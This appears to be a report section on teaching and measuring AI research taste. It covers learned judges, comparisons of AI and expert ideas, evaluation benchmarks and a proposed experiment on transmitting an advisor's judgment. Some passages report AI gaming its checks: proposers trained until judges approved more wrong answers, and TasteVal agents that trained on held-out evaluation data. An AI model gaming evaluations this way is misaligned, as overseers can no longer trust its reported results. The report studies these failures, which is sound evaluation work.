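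If a is the share of answers that are correct, f is the share of wrong answers the judge approves and m is the share of correct answers it rejects, then

approval rate − a = (1 − a)f − am

The gap can't be larger than 1 − a, so a model that is usually right gives its judge few wrong answers to mistake for right ones. Zhou found a gap of only about nine points when the model wrote out its working and got about 84% of problems right. Most new research ideas aren't good, so research is closer to the first case, where the gap can be larger.

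A panel of judges didn't solve the problem. Even when Zhou required three models from different companies to agree, they approved 55% of the wrong answers after training, up from 44% before. Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was checking worked much better, cutting its approval of wrong answers from 72% to about 1%. This works because a mathematics problem has one answer to compare. A judge of research could write its own proposal first, but a difference between the two proposals wouldn't show that either was bad.

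Judges can also pass on their dislikes. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes models that could answer correctly but learned not to, because the judge doubted answers of that kind. A panel of judges that shared the doubt had the same effect. A proposer trained on the verdicts of an advisor who dislikes surveys might likewise stop suggesting them, so the advisor would never see a good one it could have written.

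### What happened when people carried out the ideas

Early evidence on AI research ideas was encouraging. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had 49 language processing researchers each propose a new way of prompting language models. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics, and a model rewrote all the proposals in one style. Other researchers, who didn't know which proposals were AI-generated, rated the AI ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty on average, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas.

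The experts may not have offered their best work. Most thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their past ideas. The agent wrote 4,000 ideas per topic and submitted only those it ranked highest. Only about 200 of the 4,000 were distinct, so generating more would mostly have produced repeats.

The agent was also weak at ranking its own ideas. The ideas that one of the researchers picked from the agent's output had an average overall score of 5.34, compared with 4.85 for the agent's own choices and 4.68 for the experts' ideas. This is only one person's selection, but it suggests that the agent had written better ideas than the ones it picked, and that better judging alone would have improved its proposals.

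Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then tested whether the ideas worked. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers either an AI idea or an expert's idea, without telling them which. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on the experiments and wrote short papers, which new reviewers scored.

| Average score out of 10 | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
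|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure. They finished slightly behind the experts' ideas. With only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance, but chance is much less likely to explain the larger fall in the AI ideas' scores.

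Reviewers of the original proposals had often assumed the method would work. Once they had results, they noticed weak comparisons, heavy computing requirements and methods that barely improved on simple ones. The researchers had replaced the studies with human participants promised in some AI proposals with automatic scoring, but leaving those projects out didn't change the conclusion.

This is a problem for anyone who trains a judge on opinions of untested ideas, because a reward model could predict those opinions perfectly and still reward a proposer for ideas that sound better than they are. The scores before and after the experiments were only weakly related, and the AI ideas that reviewers had first found most exciting tended to end up less exciting than the other AI ideas. The thousands of scientists' ratings that Bao and colleagues collected were also opinions of untested ideas, as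 were *TIGER*'s.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is very old, and prompting methods are a narrow subject. Kanke's results with newer models were more encouraging, but the judges were models too. No one seems to have repeated the 2025 comparison with current models and people doing the work on both sides.

### A narrower range of ideas

A model may keep proposing the same kind of idea, even if each idea is reasonable. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) took 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences and, for each one, identified four to eight earlier papers it seemed to build on. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and asked for a new idea. Another model then classified every idea by the gap it addressed and by its method.

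| Kind of idea | Published papers | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| The gap is a missing connection between separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| The method combines or unifies existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |

The published papers replaced one faulty component, or separated two things that earlier work had confused, more often than the models' ideas did. Given the same earlier papers, two models from different companies also produced ideas that were closer to each other than to the idea in the published paper.

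The task itself partly encourages models to propose ideas about missing connections. A model that is given six related papers and asked to find gaps across them will naturally try to connect them, whereas the human researchers may have started from a failed experiment or a conversation. Chen and colleagues still found the same preference with other prompts. Longer reasoning strengthened it, raising the share of such ideas from 49.7% to 71.1% in one small model.

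A judge may not notice that a set of ideas lacks variety. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas scored slightly higher than the published ones for identifying a precise problem and avoiding generic wording, but as a set they were much less varied. If a judge only compares ideas in pairs, and ideas that combine two popular methods usually win, the proposer's best strategy is to propose such a combination every time.

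### Ahead of their time, or just weaker?

*IdeaTaste* is a benchmark that compares proposals based on the literature up to 2025 with papers from 2026. It covers six models, four areas of AI research and more than 90,000 proposals.

For citations, the benchmark divides the number of sources that a proposal and a paper share by the total number of different sources they cite. If each cites 25 sources and they have ten in common, the overlap is 10/40, or 0.25. The benchmark finds the closest paper for each proposal and the closest proposal for each paper, then combines the two averages. This prevents a model from scoring well by copying one narrow area of the field.

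To compare ideas, a language model breaks each document into five parts: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model checks which parts of a 2026 paper appear in any of the five most similar proposals. Rarer matches count for more. Each part has a weight of −log₂ p, where p is the share of 2026 papers that match another 2026 paper on that part. A match therefore counts for 1 if half the papers have it and 4 if one in 16 do.

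Papers from 2026 don't match one another very closely either. They scored 16% to 21% on citations and 11% to 14% on ideas, which *IdeaTaste* calls the human level. On average, the AI proposals reached about 26% of that level on citations and 18% on ideas. A gap remained even when there were as many proposals as papers.

A proposal can address the same problem as a paper but miss its approach. In one example, a language model was too large for fast memory, and loading its parts wasted time. The 2026 paper retrained the model to reuse parts it had already loaded, while one AI proposal left the model unchanged and added a system to predict which parts it would need next.

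Nothing is obviously wrong with that proposal, and matching few human ideas doesn't necessarily mean poor taste. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas but received by far the lowest ratings from expert reviewers. An unmatched idea could also be ahead of its time. To check, eleven reviewers rated 96 proposals and 96 papers without knowing their source. Half of each group had a counterpart in the other.

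| Average score out of 100 | Overall | Feasibility | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with a matching proposal | 50.0 | 74.5 | 69.0 |
| Papers without one | 49.0 | 76.3 | 72.4 |
| Proposals with a matching paper | 39.2 | 66.2 | 54.2 |
| Proposals without one | 37.9 | 61.5 | 46.6 |

Reviewers thought the unmatched proposals were the least likely to succeed, which is some evidence that most of them were weak ideas. It isn't conclusive, because an idea ahead of its time might also look unlikely to work, and the 2025 study showed that reviewers predict results poorly. The reviewers also suspected that AI had written 86% of the proposals, compared with 39% of the papers, so hiding the source didn't work very well. And the papers had an advantage, because researchers had already dropped many of the ideas that failed.

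Most of the six models were small or inexpensive, and none was among the strongest of late 2026. One of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote proposals that reviewers rated above the papers for soundness and contribution, but not for feasibility or expected success. Stronger models may do better, but in Hall and Myers's comparison with Snyder, models from 2026 were far better at designing studies than at choosing questions.

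### Is a learned judge enough?

A learned judge can change what a model proposes, and a good one can find ideas that the model would otherwise throw away. The evidence doesn't show that a judge can teach a model to propose good research. Neither Tong and colleagues nor the *TIGER* team carried out the ideas their trained models proposed, and the 2025 study gives good reason to doubt that ideas judged good beforehand would still be judged good after the experiments.

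Replacing the judge with real results removes one source of error, but the proposer can still settle on simple ideas, as it did when Si and colleagues tried this in 2026. Their other method, which searched for ideas without changing the models' weights, worked better. In each round, a model wrote variations on ideas that had already beaten the starting solution, along with new ideas that had to differ from earlier ones. Within ten rounds, the search raised a small model's accuracy in mathematics from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best result from students in a Stanford course. On their other problem, it cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the human record was 2.1 minutes. The feedback helped most when the system also made the model keep trying different ideas.

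An advisor could provide some of that pressure while the proposer is training. *TIGER* collected all of its researchers' ratings before training, so its reward model had to score kinds of ideas they had never rated. If an advisor read twenty of the model's latest ideas each week and added his verdicts to the judge's training data, he would notice an empty placeholder immediately and a run of similar ideas soon after. Even if he thought each of the twenty was decent, he might tell the model to look for a different kind of question, which a judge that only compares ideas in pairs can't do.

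## How to test whether taste has been passed on

Suppose the student's advisor has spent 60 hours giving a model verdicts and critiques, and now wants to know whether its judgment has improved. He needs new proposals to test it on and a standard to check its answers against. People who evaluate AI research judgment have used four such standards.

| Yardstick | What it measures | How long it takes |
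|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts | Whether the model prefers the work that experienced researchers prefer | Hours to weeks |
| Reception by the field | Whether other researchers go on to publish, cite or use the work | Years |
| Forecasts of results | Whether the model can predict what an experiment will show | As long as the experiment |
| Success of directed research | Whether projects go well when the model directs them | Days for a small experiment, years for a line of research |

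Jaffe and Sherburn note that most tests of research judgment use finished work to avoid waiting for results. But a model tested this way may have hints of the outcome.

### Agreement with experts

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can spot a bad experiment before anyone runs it. They call a proposal sound if its experiments could test its hypothesis, whatever the result. They took papers submitted to the ICLR conference between 2022 and 2026, had a model reduce each one to a proposal without results, and kept only papers whose reviewers largely agreed about their soundness. Twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then judged the resulting 641 sound and 458 unsound proposals.

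| Instructions to the models | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.8% | 74.0% |
| Reject unless clearly strong | 36.2% | 19.9% |

The strict instructions led the models to reject more proposals but did not make them better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. Their accuracy, averaged over the two groups, was 59% with the ordinary instructions and 58% with the strict ones. GPT-5.4, the best judge under the ordinary instructions, rejected every proposal under the strict ones.

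If an advisor rejects 80% of the proposals he reads, a model that rejects every proposal will agree with him 80% of the time on a yes-or-no test. The evaluator can avoid this problem by asking which of two proposals is better, as long as they show each pair in both orders.

The ICLR reviewers had read whole papers, so they may have marked down a good design because its results were disappointing. To check, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and experimental plan alone. The models approved about 65% of the unsound proposals in this group, whether the reviewers or the 12 researchers decided which ones were unsound. Memorization doesn't seem to explain the results either, since hiding the names of methods changed the results by only about one percentage point.

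GPT-5.4 detected gross errors. When Ho and colleagues planted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment in 100 good proposals, its approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It had more trouble with subtle flaws like the one in the student's doubt training. Newer models may be better at catching these.

Sometimes the expert standard is mostly one person's judgment. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) measured how well models reason about questions that experiments can't settle, such as those in philosophy. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed the index with Anthropic. Sixty percent of the score depends on how closely a model's ratings of 1,461 arguments match human ratings, and Cooper rated nearly all of the arguments. Because human ratings are noisy, the researchers estimate that an ideal model would score about 85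 out of 100 on this part. The other two parts count for 20% each and have a ceiling of about 100, so the ceiling for the whole index is about 91. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1.

One part of the index needs no expert verdicts. If a model gives a 30% probability to A but a 40% probability to A and B both being true, it has made a mistake whether or not A is true. A test of taste could look for similar contradictions, such as circular preferences. Passing wouldn't prove much, though, because a model that rejected every survey would also be consistent.

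Experts can also rate what a model proposes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates the tests of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, gives the results of two of the less clear-cut tasks. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They also designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Designing an evaluation means deciding what is worth measuring and how, so it tests more of research taste than fixing a program does.

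### Reception by the field

Citations reward prestige and fashion, and they also arrive late. The essay *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a common argument that only time can show how much a research idea mattered, since even peer review often can't.

Evaluators can shorten the wait by measuring how quickly a paper collects citations. They fit a straight line, C(t) = a + bt, to its total citations after t months, and b is the monthly rate. A steadily cited paper with 30 citations after five months and 90 after 15 has a rate of six a month. This measure favours techniques that other researchers can use immediately, and a paper that takes three years to attract attention will look like a failure.

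In an informal trial of this method, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 tried to rank 38 papers from early 2024 on improving models' reasoning by how quickly they gathered citations. When shown only a short description of each idea, all three models did about equally badly. The people who ran the trial considered citation speed a flawed measure. The trial also had no human scores, so nobody knows whether a good researcher would have done better. All the papers had at least 20 citations, which probably made ranking harder by removing the obvious failures. Gemini reached a correlation of 0.525 with the true ranking when it could read each paper's introduction and methods, but those sections often discuss the results.

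A test that takes years can still show whether a way of teaching works. A laboratory could store the model's judgments today, check them in 2030, and learn whether the advisor's feedback had helped, even though the model would be obsolete by then. *IdeaTaste* needs only a year, because it compares proposals with the next year's papers.

### Forecasts of results

An experiment's result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the idea. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether a model could predict which of two methods from AI papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, did better on most of a paper's benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for searching earlier papers. It was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, compared with 51.9% when it had the same search tool but no fine-tuning.

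They understate the performance of the model without fine-tuning by describing it as no better than guessing. As in Tong and colleagues' tests, a pair counted as correct only if the model gave the right answer in both orders, so guessing would have scored 25%. Some of the improvement from fine-tuning may also be greater consistency.

A model could also do well on published papers by always choosing the newer of two methods, because researchers seldom publish a new method that loses to the old ones. Wen, Si and colleagues checked the cases where the older method won, and found that the fine-tuned model did about as well on them. They also added the names of famous laboratories to descriptions of the losing methods, which misled the model only a little. Then they had a language model suggest hundreds of other possible shortcuts, such as preferring ideas with more advanced mathematics. The fine-tuned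 model was right 81.3% of the time on average when a shortcut pointed to the right answer, and 68.5% when the shortcut pointed to the wrong one. Some of that gap may exist because an impressive idea that fails is hard for anyone to spot.

Wen, Si and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers, who worked in groups of five on 45 of the pairs. The majority verdict was right on 22 pairs, no better than guessing. The model was right on 29, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Individual researchers agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time. Because each person's own vote counts towards the majority, five people tossing coins would agree with theirs 69% of the time, so the researchers had little opinion in common.

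The study's most convincing test is also its smallest. It used new, unreleased prompting ideas that researchers had carried out for Si and colleagues. The model predicted whether each idea would beat an existing method and was right in 21 of 33 cases. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes small fine-tuned models that forecast such contests at least as well as frontier models. The outcomes come from leaderboards, public rankings of methods by benchmark score, which can contain errors. The paper acknowledges that it has not yet measured how much the forecasts would help a system choose among its own ideas.

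Forecasting results tests only part of taste. The advisor never doubted that the student's survey would work. A model could predict every result correctly and still recommend a project that nobody needed.

### Success of directed research

The most realistic test is to let a model direct research and judge the results, but somebody has to define success. TasteVal uses automatic scores, which can mislead. METR's *Notes* include a finding from March 2026 that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. A model can also cheat. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model look for cheating in every TasteVal attempt and confirmed the cases by hand. In a third of the submissions they threw out, the agent had trained on data reserved for checking its progress. They found no cheating in the leading models' final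 submissions.

Experts who know the problem well can judge research that has no automatic score. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), researchers who had written two unpublished AI papers drafted the questions those papers answered. AI agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

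The reviewers found some of the agents' proposed directions impressive, but the agents abandoned these after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Their automatic reviews raised many of the objections that the experts later made, and the agents responded by adding caveats to the paper. An evaluator who had seen only the agents' proposals, or only their automatic reviews, would have rated their taste more highly.

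The reviewers had spent months on these questions, whereas TASTE's researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, and the agents couldn't find the answers online. But the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers is also a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their team is known for a particular position on AI research automation, and deliberately included collaborators who disagreed. Some of the failures may not be failures of taste. The agents ignored the paper's length limit and left more than half of one budget unspent, which better software around the model might prevent.

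### A proposed test of transmission

A high score on any of these measures doesn't show where the model's judgment came from. The model may have had that judgment before the advisor started, or improved merely by practising the format. An experiment with several copies of one model could distinguish between these explanations, but nobody appears to have run it.

Two advisors in the same field, A and B, would judge the same set of training proposals without consulting each other, and give their reasons. The laboratory would then prepare four copies of the model:

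- Copy A trains on advisor A's feedback.
- Copy B trains on advisor B's feedback.
- The shuffled copy trains on feedback from both advisors, but the laboratory first moves each piece of feedback to a different proposal at random.
- The untaught copy gets no further training.

The shuffled copy can learn the format of the answers and how often the advisors say no, but not which proposals deserved a no. It isn't a perfect control, because a comment such as "a survey won't change what anybody does" teaches something even when it appears under the wrong proposal. Comparing the shuffled copy with the untaught copy would show how much it had learned despite the shuffling.

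Some months later, the advisors and all four copies would judge new pairs of proposals. The laboratory should ask the copies which proposal is better, without mentioning either advisor, because asking what A would prefer tests only whether a copy can imitate A on request. The two questions gave different scores in Baig and colleagues' benchmark. The laboratory would also carry out a sample of the proposals. It would have to decide in advance how to measure success, and whoever measured it should not know what the advisors and copies chose.

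Let s_AB be the share of advisor B's verdicts that copy A matches, with the copy first and the advisor second. The teacher-specific gain is the average advantage of the matching teacher over the other one:

G = ½[(s_AA − s_BA) + (s_BB − s_AB)]

Comparing the copies on both advisors' verdicts prevents the common mistake of confusing better general judgment with an advisor's taste. If A wrote clearer critiques, copy A might become the better judge overall. It would then beat copy B on both advisors' verdicts, and its lead on B's would cancel out its lead on A's.

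*TIGER* provides the four numbers for this formula, but for reward models rather than complete systems. Training on a researcher's own ratings instead of the other researcher's added 1.9 points for one and 5.4 for the other, so the gain is ½(1.9 + 5.4), or about 3.7 points. *TIGER* had no shuffled copy and didn't check whether the preferred ideas worked, so we can't tell whether the gain reflects better judgment or only closer imitation.

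### Reading the results

The numbers in this table are invented for a case in which the shuffled copy matches 60% of each advisor's verdicts and picks the more successful of two projects 55% of the time.

| Result | Matches its own teacher | Matches the other teacher | Gain, G | Picks the more successful project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General skill | 68% | 68% | 0 points | 62% |
| Personal taste | 68% | 60% | 8 points | 59% |
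| Mimicry | 68% | 60% | 8 points | 55% |

The teaching may have worked even if the gain is zero. If both copies improve equally and pick better projects, the advisors have taught them something that good researchers share. The laboratory could then train another copy on a first-year student's feedback to find out whether teaching this requires an expert.

If an AI copy of an advisor gets better at predicting only that advisor's verdicts, it has learned something specific to that advisor, and research outcomes show whether what it learned is useful. A copy can also mimic its advisor without this advisor-specific gain. For example, two advisors might both dislike surveys for no good reason, and both of their copies might learn that dislike.

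### How many comparisons

With 92 pairs, TASTE's scores have a ten-point margin of error (1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) for a model that scores 60%). TASTE can distinguish a score of 60% from one of 80%, but it could miss the much smaller improvement that teaching might well produce.

To compare two copies with success rates p₁ and p₂ on separate sets of pairs, the number needed in each set is roughly

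n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). For a rise from 60% to 65%, n is 7.84 × 0.4675 / 0.0025, or roughly 1,500 comparisons per group. The comparisons must be independent, because ten pairs that all include the same proposal provide much less information than ten pairs that share no proposals.

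Giving both copies the same pairs makes the test more efficient, because only the pairs they answer differently affect the comparison. If the copies differ on 20% of pairs, about 630 pairs (7.84 × 0.20 / 0.0025) would be enough to detect a five-point difference.

When both advisors judge the same pairs, the pairs they agree on add nothing to the teacher-specific gain, G, because copy A scores the same against both verdicts and the two scores cancel. If the advisors disagree on a quarter of the pairs, G therefore cannot exceed 25 points, even if each copy matches its teacher perfectly. The laboratory could look for pairs likely to divide the advisors, but it would need a separate set of ordinary pairs to measure general skill.

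More pairs don't remove the chance differences that can arise between copies trained on the same feedback, so the laboratory should train several copies for each advisor. Thousands of verdicts from two advisors would also reveal little about advisors in general, so ten advisors with fewer verdicts each would be more informative.

### What a laboratory could run now

The agreement half of the test needs only an open model and two advisors. Each advisor would spend about 27 hours giving training verdicts and 11 hours judging 630 test pairs, plus whatever time they spent explaining their reasons.

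Measuring the outcomes takes much more time and money. Testing 630 separate pairs means carrying out 1,260 proposals. Si and colleagues' researchers spent 103 hours on each proposal, and at that rate one person would need about 65 years. AI agents could finish sooner if the experiments were short and ran on computers. If each took ten hours at the $22 an hour that Anthropic's automated researchers cost, the total would be about $280,000. This would test the copies' judgment of experimental design. To test their judgment of which problems to choose, the laboratory could only record their predictions and wait for the outcomes.

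PhD students could take the same test. Because students choose their advisors, A's students may have shared A's taste before meeting A, so the laboratory would need to test them in their first month and again a few years later. It could then compare their gain with the model's to tell whether four points is a poor result or about as much as a student learns.
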